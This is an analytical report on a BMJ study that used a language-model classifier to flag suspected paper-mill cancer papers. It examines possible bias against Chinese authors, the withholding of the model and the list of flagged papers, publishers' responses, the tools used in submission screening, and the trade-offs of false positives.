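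This makes the objection to the BMJ classifier plausible but does not show that it is right. The classifier looks for resemblance to retracted papers, not for machine-written text. But like MAGE, it learned from labelled examples and could have picked up any habit of language they shared. Someone could test this by repeating the editing experiment on the BMJ classifier. If genuine abstracts by Chinese authors tended to lose their flags after a native speaker corrected the English, the classifier would be penalising authors for their language, and those who could not afford an editor would suffer most.

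Two of the BMJ study's results count against a simple language effect. First, non-native English speakers also wrote most of the Nordic control papers, and the classifier rarely flagged those papers. But Scandinavian researchers tend to write very fluent English, so this result rules out only the crudest version of the objection.

The second result is that the classifier flagged under 2% of epidemiology papers across all countries. Chinese institutions wrote 19% of the whole collection. If they also wrote 19% of the epidemiology papers, the classifier flagged at most about 11% of those, even if every flagged epidemiology paper was Chinese. It flagged 36% of Chinese papers overall. A classifier that reacted mainly to Chinese authors' English should have flagged many more in epidemiology. The classifier could still be unfair to Chinese authors who do laboratory work, where the subject and phrasing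 are closer to those of mill papers.

### What the authors have withheld

Outsiders could easily answer most of these questions if they had the classifier, but Scancar and colleagues have not released the trained model or its code because, they say, people trying to evade fraud detection could misuse them. They have not published the list of flagged papers either. They write that Barnett will supply it "upon reasonable request", but do not define what is reasonable.

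The worry about misuse is serious. With a copy of the model, a paper mill could score each manuscript before submission and reword it until the score fell below the threshold, which would take minutes with an AI writing tool. The data would still be fake, but the classifier would no longer flag the paper. This would weaken screening at the three journals that already use the classifier on new submissions, without telling authors when it flags their papers.

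Secrecy offers only partial protection, however. PubMed, the Retraction Watch database, the sleuths' lists and the original BERT model are all public, and the paper explains how the researchers chose the examples, split the abstracts into sentences and averaged the scores. A competent programmer could use these to build a similar classifier, and a mill that rewrote its manuscripts to get past the copy would probably get many of them past the real classifier too.

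Independent researchers can also build an imitation of the classifier to test the method. If several versions trained on different controls all flagged about a third of Chinese cancer papers, the result would look much more reliable. If the share dropped sharply once the controls included ordinary Chinese papers, the critics would have a strong case. But an imitation would not flag exactly the same papers, so it couldn't show whether a particular flag in the BMJ study was right.

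Outsiders need the list to do that. But publishing it in full, together with the unflagged papers, would give anyone who wants to copy the classifier 2.6 million labelled examples. It would also cast suspicion on many innocent people. On the estimates in the previous section, between 20,000 and 108,000 of the flagged papers are genuine, and many readers would treat a public list as a list of frauds whatever warning came with it.

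Keeping the list private also harms authors. Researchers whose papers are on it may never find out. Those who do can't learn what raised the score, and the study describes no procedure for contesting a flag. This would matter less if the flags were used only in a statistical study. But once someone passes the list to a journal or an employer, the author should be able to see the accusation and answer it with raw data, laboratory records or other evidence that the work took place. A journal's ordinary investigation can allow this if the journal looks for evidence beyond the flag.

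The country figures are public, and individual honest Chinese researchers have no way to answer them. An editor who remembers only the 36% may read the next manuscript from a Chinese hospital with more suspicion than it deserves.

Some checks would reveal nothing useful to paper mills. The paper charts flags by year and by country separately. A chart of Chinese papers by year would show their flag rate in the early 2000s, which would put a rough upper limit on the false positive rate among Chinese papers at the time. The overall flag rate was about 1% in those years, but China then published a small part of the world's cancer research, so a high rate among its papers could have had little effect on the average.

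A better check would use recent papers. An outside group could collect genuine laboratory studies from ordinary Chinese institutions, confirm each one from its raw data, and match them with similar studies from other countries. Barnett's team could then run the classifier on both sets and return the results without releasing the model. With 300 Chinese papers, the group could measure a false-positive rate of 12% to within about four percentage points. Confirming that all 300 studies took place would be slow, but it would depend more on the laboratories' cooperation than on access to the code.

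## How did publishers, journals and integrity specialists respond?

Scancar and colleagues keep the list of flagged papers private, but they name the publishers. Most of them had substantial numbers of flagged papers, and the biggest do not appear to have commented publicly on theirs.

### Which publishers had the most flagged papers?

| Publisher | Flagged cancer papers | Share of its cancer papers |
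|---|---|---|
| Springer Nature | 40,293 | around 10% |
| Elsevier | 39,753 | around 10% |
| John Wiley and Sons | 28,330 | around 10% |
| Spandidos Publications | 19,043 | 38% |
| E-Century Publishing | 4,620 | 44% |
| IOS Press | 3,079 | 30% |
| Ivyspring International | 3,065 | 30% |
| Verduci Editore | 2,834 | 67% |
| International Scientific Literature | 1,261 | 45% |

Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley have the most flagged papers because they publish so much. Together they account for about 41% of all flagged papers, but their flag rate of around 10% is about average, so they must also have published roughly 41% of the papers screened. The six smaller publishers in the table produced only 3% of the papers screened but 13% of those flagged.

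Readers need the percentage of flagged papers to decide how far to trust a journal, and the number of flagged papers shows how much work an investigation would take. A team closing ten cases every working day would need about 16 years to investigate Springer Nature's flagged papers and just over a year to investigate Verduci's.

The percentages are not quite comparable, though. Verduci's comes from one journal, the *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences*, and International Scientific Literature's comes from *Medical Science Monitor*. The figures for the three largest publishers are averages over more than 500 journals. Some of those journals could have rates as high as Verduci's without raising the averages much.

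A high percentage of flagged papers is also harder to attribute to classifier error. Corrected for misclassification, the estimated share of mill papers among the Verduci journal's cancer papers is about 77%, using the error rates from either of the study's main tests. The estimate would still be about 71% if the classifier wrongly flagged 20% of the genuine papers there. For a publisher with 10% of its papers flagged, a false-alarm rate of 10% would account for every flag.

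Differences in authors and subjects could explain some of the gap between publishers. The classifier flagged 36% of all Chinese cancer papers, so a publisher with only Chinese authors would have about that share flagged even if its journals were no worse than others. That is close to Spandidos's 38% but only about half of Verduci's 67%. Spandidos was also the second most common publisher among the retracted papers that Scancar and colleagues drew on to train the classifier. They stripped journal-specific formatting from the abstracts, but the classifier may still have learned phrasing that is common in Spandidos journals, including in honest papers.

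Wiley was the most common publisher in that set because of its bulk retractions at Hindawi. The researchers left their training papers in the collection they screened, so Wiley's total includes some papers it had already retracted. The effect is small, because even if Wiley had published all 2,270 cancer papers with a paper-mill retraction, they would make up 8% of its flagged papers.

The Verduci journal had a poor reputation before the study. *A MAGIcal Special ERMPS Issue* (December 2023), a post on image-fraud specialist Elisabeth Bik's blog Science Integrity Digest, called it "a safe space for paper mills". The post's main example was a special issue of 16 papers, all by one author who appeared to be advertising his own supplement business and declared no conflict of interest. If that is right, it shows weak editorial control that mills could exploit, but it is not itself evidence of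 mill papers. Scancar and colleagues report that the Chinese government had listed some of the publishers with high flag rates as "in conflict with academic rigour".

### What have the publishers said?

A web search found no public reply to the study from Springer Nature, Elsevier, Wiley, Spandidos or Verduci, and no statement from any journal that it would rescreen its archive. The search did not cover International Scientific Literature, E-Century, Ivyspring or IOS Press by name, so they may have replied publicly. Any of these companies may also have commented to a reporter or contacted the researchers privately.

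They have been able to respond since 3 September 2025, when the researchers posted a preprint (a public draft not yet accepted by a journal) that already gave the 9.87% figure. *The BMJ* published the paper nearly five months later.

The trial of the classifier on new submissions at three journals is the clearest sign that any publisher takes it seriously. Scancar and colleagues identify the journals' publisher only as "a major publisher". The trial does not commit that publisher to any action on papers it has already published.

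Publishers had spoken about paper mills in general before the study. An early 2025 article on the website of GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that Wiley said its new detection tool flagged up to one in seven submissions. Sabina Alam, director of publishing ethics and integrity at Taylor & Francis, called the problem "absolutely huge". Springer Nature had built its own checks for nonsense text and duplicated images, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*.

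After those remarks, Wiley would find it hard to call the BMJ figure implausible. Wiley's own tool flagged one in seven submissions, about 14%, which is more than the roughly 10% of Wiley's published cancer papers that the BMJ classifier flagged. The tools are different, however, and many of the submissions Wiley flagged were presumably never published.

In *A new chapter for a better Bioscience Reports*, an editorial that predates the study, the journal's editor-in-chief and deputy described a rising number of paper-mill submissions. Based on what they had received, they singled out work on cancer biomarkers, including studies of small RNAs, analyses of public datasets and experiments that knock out a single gene. They also mentioned the "tadpole paper mill", named after the shape of the bands in its Western blots, which are images that show which proteins a sample contains. Much of this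 is the kind of research in which the classifier later found most of its flagged papers.

The closest Elsevier came to a statement was in December 2026, and it concerned one journal, *Biomedicine & Pharmacotherapy*. A spokesperson described a "comprehensive review" of the journal that had found problems with "image integrity, authorship changes and citations", according to Retraction Watch's *Elsevier journal previously targeted by paper mills has retracted 136 papers* (2026). The quoted remarks do not link the review to the BMJ study, and the classifier uses none of those three kinds of evidence.

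A publisher has understandable reasons to stay quiet. It can't look up its flagged papers without asking Barnett for the list. Publicly accepting the figure would cast suspicion on thousands of its authors, and disputing it convincingly would require an investigation.

But publishers are better placed than anyone to do that. Their submission systems record who uploaded a manuscript, which reviewers the authors suggested and whether anyone was added to the author list late. Editors can also ask for original images and data. A publisher could use those records to audit a random sample of its flagged papers. The publisher would also benefit if the audit showed that most of the flags were false.

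### Why did The BMJ's editorial call for more transparency?

*The BMJ* published a linked editorial, *AI for detecting paper mill papers*, by Cristina Candal-Pedreira and Alberto Ruano-Ravina on 26 March 2026. They are sympathetic but not entirely detached, since they published a study of retracted paper-mill papers in the same journal in 2022, which Scancar and colleagues cite in support of their results. They called the new study "timely and necessary" and wrote, more cautiously, that it showed large-scale detection "might be feasible".

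The editorial gives four reasons why mill papers are hard to detect:

- the papers are spread over many journals, and people usually examine them one at a time;
- checking after publication depends on a small number of specialist sleuths;
- some journals may have little incentive to admit that they have a large problem, and there have been reports of editors taking part;
- many researchers do not know that paper mills exist.

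The classifier helps most with the first, because a template that looks unremarkable in one abstract becomes noticeable across thousands. It could also save the sleuths time by narrowing their search, but only if they can get the list of flagged papers.

A better detector does nothing about the incentives. A journal that finds 500 fake papers in its archive has to pay for investigations and deal with angry authors, and it may lose its place in the indexes that universities use to judge publications. If it doesn't look, it may avoid all of this for years. A better detector will also change very little if the editor using it is working with a paper mill.

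To change the incentives, Candal-Pedreira and Ruano-Ravina suggest showing each journal's retraction count and rate next to its impact indicators, the citation scores researchers often use to choose where to publish. They also want retracted papers and expressions of concern to be clearly marked on researchers' profiles, such as those in ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a unique identifier, and Web of Science, a large citation index.

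The problem with the first proposal is that a retraction count depends on both how many bad papers a journal published and how willing it was to remove them. A journal that ignored every complaint would look better than one that retracted its bad papers. Displaying the count could therefore discourage the retractions sought in the editorial. Showing the number of unresolved complaints alongside it would help, because complaints that a journal ignored would still appear in its figures.

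Marking retractions on researchers' profiles would put pressure on the people who buy papers. If an academic bought an authorship to win promotion, the promotion committee would see the retraction on their profile. But the mark would appear on every co-author's profile, including those of any who knew nothing of the purchase, and on the profiles of people whose papers were retracted for honest mistakes. Including the reason for the retraction would make the mark fairer.

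### Was Oncotarget answering the study?

Two weeks after the BMJ editorial, the cancer journal *Oncotarget* published detailed figures on its own retractions and on papers that an outside tool had rated high-risk, in *Oncotarget: Past, Present and Future* (2026). Despite the timing, this piece by the journal's Scientific Integrity Office almost certainly arose separately from the BMJ study. Neither it nor the publisher's press release, Impact Journals' *Oncotarget editorial highlights advances in scientific integrity and publishing transparency* (2026), mentions the study or paper mills.

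The office also says it raised the same comparison between journals with a features editor at *Nature* in October 2024, almost a year before the preprint. It contacted another *Nature* journalist in August 2025 and says it got no response.

The office's main complaint is about Web of Science. Clarivate, the company that runs the index, dropped *Oncotarget* in January 2018, three months after naming it a "rising star", according to Retraction Watch's *When a journal is delisted, authors pay a price*. MEDLINE, the US government's index of biomedical journals, had stopped including the journal's new articles in August 2017. *Oncotarget* applied to Web of Science for re-evaluation at the end of 2020. The office complains that the process has no timetable, whereas Scopus and the US National Library of Medicine usually decide within seven to nine months. It wants indexes to judge journals with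 independent analytical tools and presents its figures as part of that argument.

The figures are still unusually informative. They cover 23,790 research articles that were suitable for image checks, up to the end of 2025:

| Status | Papers | Running total as a share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Already retracted | 122 | 0.5% |
| Problems confirmed, retraction pending | 60 | 0.8% |
| Under suspicion, not yet confirmed | 250 | 1.8% |

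The percentages in the first and last rows are calculated from the journal's counts. Under the BMJ editorial's first proposal, the retraction count displayed beside *Oncotarget*'s impact indicators at the end of 2025 would have been 122, leaving out another 310 papers still in its queue. The journal planned to publish the 60 pending retractions among them in 2026, and some of the other 250 papers will probably turn out to be sound. Few journals publish a queue like this, and *Oncotarget* deserves some credit for doing so.

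Most of the retracted papers date from 2016 and 2017, when the journal published the most papers. The office blames the lack of image-checking tools at the time. It began using its own software in November 2020 and added ImageTwin, a commercial program that looks for duplicated images, in January 2023. It reports no retractions, pending or published, among papers from 2020 to 2025.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Only 757 articles from those six years were eligible for the analysis, compared with 18,394 from 2015 to 2017. At the earlier period's rate of 0.9%, about seven of the 757 would have been retracted, so the improvement may well be real. But nearly two thirds of the journal's retractions came between 2023 and 2025, often six or more years after publication, and people have not had that long to find problems in the newer papers.

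*Oncotarget*'s high-risk ratings come from Argos, a tool made by the company Scitility. *Oncotarget* explains on its website that Argos scores a paper on factors such as its authors' publication history and whether it cites retracted research, which is quite different from what a flag in the BMJ study measures. A high rating may mean that several authors have had papers retracted for misconduct. Scitility estimates that papers with a high rating are about 79 times more likely to be retracted.

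The BMJ classifier does not use an author's history, and Argos's rating does not depend on the wording of the abstract. A doctor who buys a first paper from a mill could have a clean history, so the paper could pass Argos but be flagged by the classifier for its template wording. A careful paper might pass the classifier but be flagged by Argos if some of its authors had been involved in an earlier scandal. Journals would catch more by using both tools than by using either alone, and investigations could sensibly start with papers that both flag.

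The office also uses Argos to compare *Oncotarget* with other journals. It reports that *Cancer Letters* and *Oncology Reports* had a similar spike in high-risk papers between 2015 and 2017, and that high-risk papers in *Oncology Letters* rose again in 2025. In April 2026, *Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, had the third-highest rate of high-risk papers among 49 journals that had each published more than 10,000 papers, and *PLOS One* had the eleventh-highest. These comparisons need an independent check because *Oncotarget* chose which journals to single out and has an obvious interest in looking better than they do.

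The BMJ paper's main text doesn't include a flag rate for *Oncotarget*. That rate would be useful because the journal published many cancer papers during a period when, it now admits, its checks were poor.

### What did cancer specialists and the medical press say?

The first reactions from oncology came before *The BMJ* published the study. On 31 October 2025, the cancer news site OncLive ran a commentary, *Concerns Escalate About the Fundamental Integrity of Scientific Peer-Reviewed Literature* (2025), that discusses the preprint. The commentator states clearly that a flag does not prove that a paper came from a mill, but a few lines earlier describes a growing percentage of papers as "identified as fraudulent", a reading that this warning rules out.

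The commentary also says that the top tenth of journals had a "similar percentage" of mill papers to the whole literature. In the published version, about 12% of the top journals' cancer papers in 2022 were flagged, below the figure of more than 16% that QUT gave for all journals.

Its more interesting argument concerns open-access fees, which the author's side often pays the journal so that anyone can read the paper for free. The commentator considers it painfully obvious that a paper mill, whose customers are paying, can afford these fees more easily than an individual researcher or a struggling university. The fees also give some publishers a financial reason to accept more papers, which fits the BMJ editorial's point about incentives.

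EMJ's *10% of Cancer Research May be Fake*, a medical news report, covers the BMJ paper itself. Its headline goes further than its text, which repeats the study authors' warning that flagged papers are not automatically fraudulent and calls for publishers, funders and institutions to act together.

The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), which publishes the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, comes closest to giving an official view from the profession. Its comments, published in October 2025 in The ASCO Post's *How the Proliferation of Fraudulent Scientific Papers Is Threatening the Integrity of Cancer Research*, are about paper mills in general. The article does not mention the preprint or the classifier, and most of it is an interview with Reese Richardson, who studies organised scientific fraud at Northwestern University.

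Richardson calls cancer "probably the most vulnerable field" and thinks a huge fraction of its literature is probably unreliable. He points to the many cancers and candidate drugs that a fraudster can combine. His view supports the general picture in the BMJ study but is not fully independent of it, because he has co-authored research on fraud with Jennifer Byrne.

Richardson is more direct about publishers than the BMJ editorial. His team identified 33 editors at *PLOS One* who had handled papers that were later retracted or criticised on PubPeer. One had handled 79 papers, of which the journal has retracted 49. Richardson praises *PLOS One*, which had already noticed some of these patterns and removed most of the editors before his study began. He says other publishers seem not to respond to integrity concerns at all, and the industry has no common approach. *The ASCO Post* cites an earlier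 estimate that at least 400,000 papers from 2000 to 2022 show signs of coming from paper mills, while journals retracted or corrected only about 55,000 papers for any reason in the same period.

ASCO's chief executive, Clifford Hudis, responded that the society's journals use rigorous peer review, scan accepted articles for plagiarism, and impose sanctions such as restricting authors from publishing. ASCO's conduct policy also counts submitting a ghostwritten manuscript as misconduct, which would cover most papers bought from a mill.

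These rules are reasonable, but they would not stop a competent mill. A plagiarism scan looks for text that matches earlier publications, so a mill can evade it by rewording its template. Peer reviewers generally see one manuscript at a time, so they are unlikely to notice that other journals are receiving the same study with a different gene. Hudis did not say whether ASCO's journals compare submissions with known paper-mill papers.

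## How would screening at submission work?

At least three journals already run the BMJ study's classifier on new cancer manuscripts to compare them with known paper-mill papers. Many other journals use different tools to look for signs of fraud before peer review, a practice called submission screening.

### The pilot at three journals

Scancar and colleagues describe the pilot in one paragraph. The three journals belong to the same major publisher and use the classifier only on cancer-related manuscripts. People re-examine each flagged manuscript using several other tools. The journals never reject a paper because of the flag alone, only after "serious integrity findings". They don't tell authors about a flag. According to QUT, the screening lets editors spot suspect manuscripts before sending them to reviewers.

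Neither QUT nor the researchers name the journals, and a web search found no results from the pilot. There may be none, since the researchers say they collected no data during it. Even simple counts of how many manuscripts the classifier flagged, and how many of those the second check cleared, would have been useful. To learn how many mill papers the classifier missed, the journals would also have had to run the second check on some unflagged manuscripts.

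The classifier's known error rates all come from tests on published papers. Reviewers and copy editors have often changed the abstracts of those papers, and the tests did not include rejected manuscripts. The classifier may therefore perform better or worse on new submissions.

### One manuscript from upload to decision

Suppose a hospital team uploads a study reporting that silencing a particular gene slows the growth of gastric cancer cells. The submission system passes the title and abstract to the classifier, which scores them. If the score is above the threshold, the journal's staff examine the manuscript more closely. Otherwise, it proceeds as usual, though another tool may still stop it.

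Scancar and colleagues don't say what this closer look involves. Going by other publishers' practice, staff can search for duplicated images, check that the authors' affiliations and email addresses are real, and see whether the references exist and fit the topic. For a gene study like this one, checking the reagent sequences would also make sense. If something looks wrong, the editor can ask for the original images and data. An honest team should usually be able to supply them, but someone who bought the manuscript may not. However, a paper mill can also invent raw data.

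The editor then rejects the manuscript or sends it to reviewers. STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), which draws on interviews with 18 specialists at 13 organisations, describes further checks that some publishers run after that. STM is the trade association for scientific, technical and medical publishers, so the report shows its members in a good light. Some publishers monitor the peer review itself, and some check a manuscript again after the editor decides to accept it but before telling the authors. In this late check, staff look at whether the reviews were substantive and what the authors changed during revision. It could catch a paper that a corrupt editor had accepted, which a check at upload can't do.

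### What do the main tools examine?

Unlike the classifier, Springer Nature's text tool Geppetto works on the whole manuscript. According to the trade news site Knowledgespeak, it divides a paper into sections, checks the consistency of the text in each, and scores the probability that AI generated it. Springer Nature staff then check papers with high scores. The two tools would therefore miss different papers. Geppetto could miss a mill paper that a person wrote from a template, and the classifier could miss AI-generated nonsense that didn't resemble the retracted papers.

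SnappShot, also from Springer Nature, looks for duplicated images of gels and blots in PDF files. The commercial programs ImageTwin and Proofig do similar checks and can find flipped, rotated or spliced images, including ones copied from other publications. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that such tools miss invented numbers and new AI-generated images. A mill that fakes a table of results, or generates a new blot for every paper, leaves no duplicated image for them to find.

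The STM Integrity Hub is a shared platform that publishers connect to their submission systems. It combines 20 tools, some from companies such as Clear Skies. It can also detect a manuscript that a mill has sent to several publishers at once, which editors normally can't do because they don't see each other's submissions. Luc Zimmer and Pascal Bousquet, the current and former editors-in-chief of a pharmacology journal, write that the alarm often comes from a reviewer whom two journals have asked for an opinion on the same article (Zimmer and Bousquet (2026), in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*).

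The Hub's duplicate check does this systematically. In *A community driven boost for research integrity*, Elsevier reported that 12 publishers were running 35,000 manuscripts a month through it in May 2024 and that about 1% were duplicates. The science writer Nina Notman reported in *Chemistry World* in 2025 that publishers using the check think about half of the duplicates come from mills. If both figures held at the same time, the check would have found about 175 likely mill papers a month. But the mill share is the publishers' estimate, and some honest authors also submit to two journals at once because they are impatient or don't know the rules.

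| Tool | What it examines | Known use | Published error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The BMJ study's classifier | Wording of the title and abstract | Three journals, for cancer manuscripts | Missed 13% of mill papers and wrongly flagged 1% to 4% of controls |
| Geppetto | Consistency of the text in each section | Journals on Springer Nature's newer submission platform, and the Hub | None found |
| SnappShot | Duplicated gel and blot images | Journals on Springer Nature's newer submission platform | None found |
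| ImageTwin and Proofig | Copied or altered images | *Oncotarget* and at least one publisher in STM's report use ImageTwin | None found |
| STM Integrity Hub | Results from 20 tools, and duplicates across publishers | More than 50 publishers | None found |

The companies may have measured error rates privately, but they and the publishers mostly publish counts of papers stopped, which are hard to interpret. STM (2026) reports that the Hub screens 200,000 papers a month and that publishers intercept about 1,000 of them for suspected mill activity. In September 2025, STM (2025) reported the same 1,000 out of only 125,000 papers. Either the share of papers intercepted fell from 0.8% to 0.5%, or nobody updated the 1,000. The second is quite likely because the 2026 document still dates its data to September 2025.

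The Publication Plan's *The paper mill problem* (2024) describes a trial of Wiley's own screening tool at more than 270 journals, which rejected between 600 and 1,000 manuscripts a month once they began using it. That is nearly as many as the Hub reports for dozens of publishers, which makes the Hub's count look low. However, the two counts probably cover different things. Wiley's tool compares manuscripts with known mill papers and verifies researchers' identities, but it also checks whether a manuscript fits the journal's scope, a test that many honest manuscripts fail.

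Zimmer and Bousquet's journal, which Wiley publishes, receives about 500 submissions a year. They reject 10% to 15% of these, or roughly 50 to 75 manuscripts, for "ethical concerns" before any other assessment. That category also includes plagiarism and other misconduct unrelated to paper mills.

None of these counts shows how accurate the tools are, because the number of rejected papers goes up whether a tool catches more fakes or stops more genuine papers.

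### What would happen to 1,000 submissions?

The classifier's published error rates allow a rough calculation. The table below assumes that it flags 87% of mill papers and leaves 96% of genuine papers unflagged, as in the Retraction Watch test. The result also depends on the share of submissions that come from mills, which is unknown and varies by journal. GIJN cites an analysis of 53,000 papers submitted to six publishers, in which 2% to 46% of submissions were suspect, depending on the journal.

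| Mill papers among 1,000 submissions | Caught | Missed | Genuine papers flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 39 | 31% |
| 100 | 87 | 13 | 36 | 71% |
| 460 | 400 | 60 | 22 | 95% |

If 100 of the submissions were mill papers, staff would have to examine 123 flagged manuscripts, or about 1.4 for every mill paper caught. If 20 were, they would have to examine 56, or more than three for every mill paper caught. No source reports how long one check takes. If each took an hour, the 123 checks would take one person about three working weeks.

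Peer review of those mill papers would take far more work. Zimmer and Bousquet write that journals often contact 30 or 40 people to find two willing reviewers. Sending all 87 mill papers out for review would have required 174 reviews and at least 2,600 invitations. Editors would have rejected some of the papers without review anyway, so the true saving is smaller. A journal that gets few mill papers would benefit less, because it would make 56 checks to avoid at most 34 reviews. That is probably still worthwhile if each check takes minutes, but much less so if editors have to write to every flagged author for raw data.

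A genuine manuscript has about a one in 25 chance of being flagged, however many mill papers a journal receives. But a flag should worry an editor less when mill papers are rare. At a journal where only 2% of submissions come from mills, more than two thirds of the flagged manuscripts are genuine, so an editor who treated a flag as near-proof that a manuscript came from a mill would usually be wrong.

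A flag does an honest author little harm if the second check clears the paper quickly. How reliably it does so is unknown, but suppose, for illustration, that the second check correctly identifies 80% of the flagged mill papers and mistakes 5% of the flagged genuine ones for mill papers. Of the 123 flagged manuscripts in the middle row, the journal would then reject about 70 mill papers and two genuine ones. If it rejected every flagged manuscript, it would stop 87 mill papers but also reject 36 genuine ones. In this example, the pilot's rule against automatic rejection spares about 34 genuine papers but lets through about 17 more mill papers.

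The example assumes that the checkers judge each manuscript independently of the software. But someone who knows that software has flagged a manuscript may start reading ordinary sloppiness as evidence of fraud. Zimmer and Bousquet complain that an alert may contain only a warning that an article has a high risk of coming from a mill, with little information to help them weigh it.

Another problem would appear if many journals adopted the same classifier. It always gives the same text the same score, so an honest author whose abstract happened to resemble paper-mill text would be flagged at one journal after another. The author's next paper might well be flagged too, if it had a similar subject and style. This hardly matters with three journals, but with hundreds, some researchers could face extra checks and delays for years without learning why. Laboratory researchers in China might be the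 most affected.

More submissions also mean more false alarms. If the Hub applied a tool with a 4% false-alarm rate to 200,000 papers a month, it would wrongly flag nearly 8,000 of them. STM acknowledges that false positives still need work because too many would create "unsustainable workloads". A journal with few staff could raise the classifier's threshold and check only the highest-scoring manuscripts, but it would then miss more mill papers. If the 99% specificity from the sleuths' test held for submissions, the classifier would flag only about nine genuine papers in the middle row instead of 36.

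### The case for checking before peer review

Bauchner and Rivara (2026), in *Using AI to improve peer review and research integrity in scientific journals*, argue that biomedical journals now publish more than 3 million papers a year, too many for people alone to check. Under their proposal, AI would examine a manuscript before an editor reads it, much as plagiarism software already does at many journals. The AI would look for manipulated images and false references, and check whether the authors had registered a trial in advance and followed the reporting guidelines. The editor would then reject the manuscript, return it to the authors with comments or send it to reviewers.

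Their commentary appeared nine days after the BMJ study but doesn't mention the study or paper mills. They cite evidence that AI can check whether a trial report follows reporting guidelines and whether its statistical analyses were appropriate. This supports using AI for routine checks, but it is little evidence that AI can catch fakes, since a competent mill can follow a reporting guideline. They also warn that AI review could be biased, and that journals must keep authors' data confidential and stop any language model from using it for other purposes. The BMJ classifier is fairly safe on confidentiality because it needs only the title and abstract and is small enough for a publisher to run on its own computers.

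A stronger argument for screening is that papers are hard to remove after publication. An editor with doubts can decline a manuscript before acceptance, but once it is published, the journal has to gather evidence, contact the authors and their institutions, and justify a retraction. STM says that complicated cases can last months or years. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* puts the average time from publication to retraction at about 34 months across all kinds of retraction. Small publishers have this problem too. In CSIRO Publishing's *Safeguarding Research Integrity with Technology and Innovation*, Alice Hall, the publisher's head of journals editorial and research integrity, describes such cases as often complex and slow to resolve.

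Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, doubts that better tools will fix the underlying problem. Notman reports that he thinks there are more papers than peer review can handle, and that the only real remedy is to have fewer peer-reviewed papers. Researchers could post more of their work on preprint servers instead. He also blames publishers, whose business models reward them for publishing more. He seems right about the causes, but that is little reason to leave submissions unscreened. He accepts that the change would require a complete turnaround by academia and publishers, and paper mills will keep submitting papers in the meantime.

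### Can small journals afford it?

The largest publishers have integrity teams of more than 100 people. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026), Springer Nature's team has 55, and its research integrity director, Chris Graf, said the team had tripled in size in recent years. A society with one journal may have only a part-time editor and an assistant. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* warns that the cost of licences, computing and expertise could widen existing inequalities, with journals in poorer countries losing most.

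Publishers have responded by sharing their detection tools. Springer Nature gave Geppetto's technology to STM in April 2025, as it announced in *Springer Nature donates its unique AI tool that identifies problematic text* (2025), and Elsevier has also contributed detection technology. STM says that the Hub makes the donated text tool available to publishers of all sizes. The number of publishers using the Hub rose from more than 35 in September 2025 to more than 50 in June 2026, which is some evidence that sharing works. But there are thousands of publishers, and STM concedes that its collaborative projects reach only a limited proportion of them.

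Shared software also leaves the most expensive part, the human check, with each journal. STM's *Case Study* of IOP Publishing, a physics publisher with more than 100 journals, describes how spotting retracted references and odd phrasing by hand had stretched its staff. Automation can help with that, but it can't be used to establish whether a hospital team in another country did the experiment. A journal that receives 56 alerts but has nobody to examine them will probably ignore them or reject the papers. Shared investigators who could examine flagged manuscripts for small journals might help more than another detector.

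### Where do rejected papers go?

When a journal rejects a paper mill's paper, the mill still has a customer waiting for it, so the obvious next step is to send it to a journal that doesn't screen. If the big publishers screen and small ones don't, fake papers could move to the journals least able to deal with them.

The Hub's duplicate check is a partial answer. It has found real duplicates, but Notman describes it as comparing papers that are under consideration at the same time, so a mill that waited for one rejection before submitting elsewhere might avoid it. The check also doesn't cover submissions to publishers that have not joined the Hub.

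Displacement could still hurt the mills' business. Scancar and colleagues cite an investigation that found one mill's prices could depend directly on a journal's impact factor. If screening kept mill papers out of the better-known journals, mills might have to charge less, and some customers might decide a paper in an obscure journal wasn't worth buying. This is plausible, but no source measures it. Researchers also often resubmit honest papers after a rejection, so a wrongly rejected author will usually find another journal after losing a few months.

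Publishers could measure the displacement fairly easily. A year after rejecting a batch of manuscripts on integrity grounds, they could search PubMed for papers with similar titles and abstracts and see which journals had published them. If most had gone to publishers outside the Hub, extending the Hub to small publishers would become more urgent than improving its tools.

### Should authors know about a flag?

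The three pilot journals keep flags secret so that mills can't learn which templates fail. A mill submits many manuscripts, and if it knew which ones the classifier had flagged, it could compare them and work out what to change. Most companies that make screening tools keep the details secret for the same reason.

But a mill can learn from rejections alone. If its papers used to reach reviewers and now come back within days, it will guess that the journal has a new check and try different wording. Secrecy makes this slower and less certain, though nobody has published evidence on how much slower.

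Undisclosed flags harm honest authors, who can't respond to them. The pilot reduces this harm by not rejecting papers on the flag alone, but Scancar and colleagues don't say whether authors are told what the serious integrity finding was or given a chance to respond.

A journal could tell authors about the finding without mentioning the flag. A message such as "Two of your images appear to be the same" gives an honest author something to answer and reveals little to a mill about how the classifier scores text. One publisher in STM's report did something similar when it received a surge of low-quality papers based on public datasets. It wrote new requirements, rejected papers that didn't meet them, and monitored whether its rejection letters explained the requirements clearly. Bauchner and Rivara also envisage sending some authors comments after the AI check. A mill would learn from such letters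 too, but producing consistent raw data is much harder for it than rewording an abstract.

### What if mills rewrite their text?

A mill without a copy of the classifier could still have a language model reword every abstract to try to get past it. Scancar and colleagues expect mills to react and acknowledge that generative AI may make automated detection harder.

Tools that look for AI-generated text don't solve this. Marie Soulière, head of editorial ethics and quality assurance at the publisher Frontiers, told Notman that adding a few typos is enough to evade them, because "AI doesn't make typos". *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* lists fluent text from current language models as a blind spot of text screening in general. Many honest researchers also use AI to improve their English, so even a perfect detector of AI text would flag many genuine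 papers.

Scancar and colleagues propose retraining the classifier as journals confirm more mill papers, and letting it read full texts. Retraining would help against mills that are slow to change. But if mill papers take close to the average 34 months to be retracted, the newest training examples will mostly be years old. By then, a mill that rewrites every manuscript with AI may no longer have a fixed template for the classifier to learn. Reading full texts would force mills to disguise more of each paper, but a language model can do that with little of the effort it took people.

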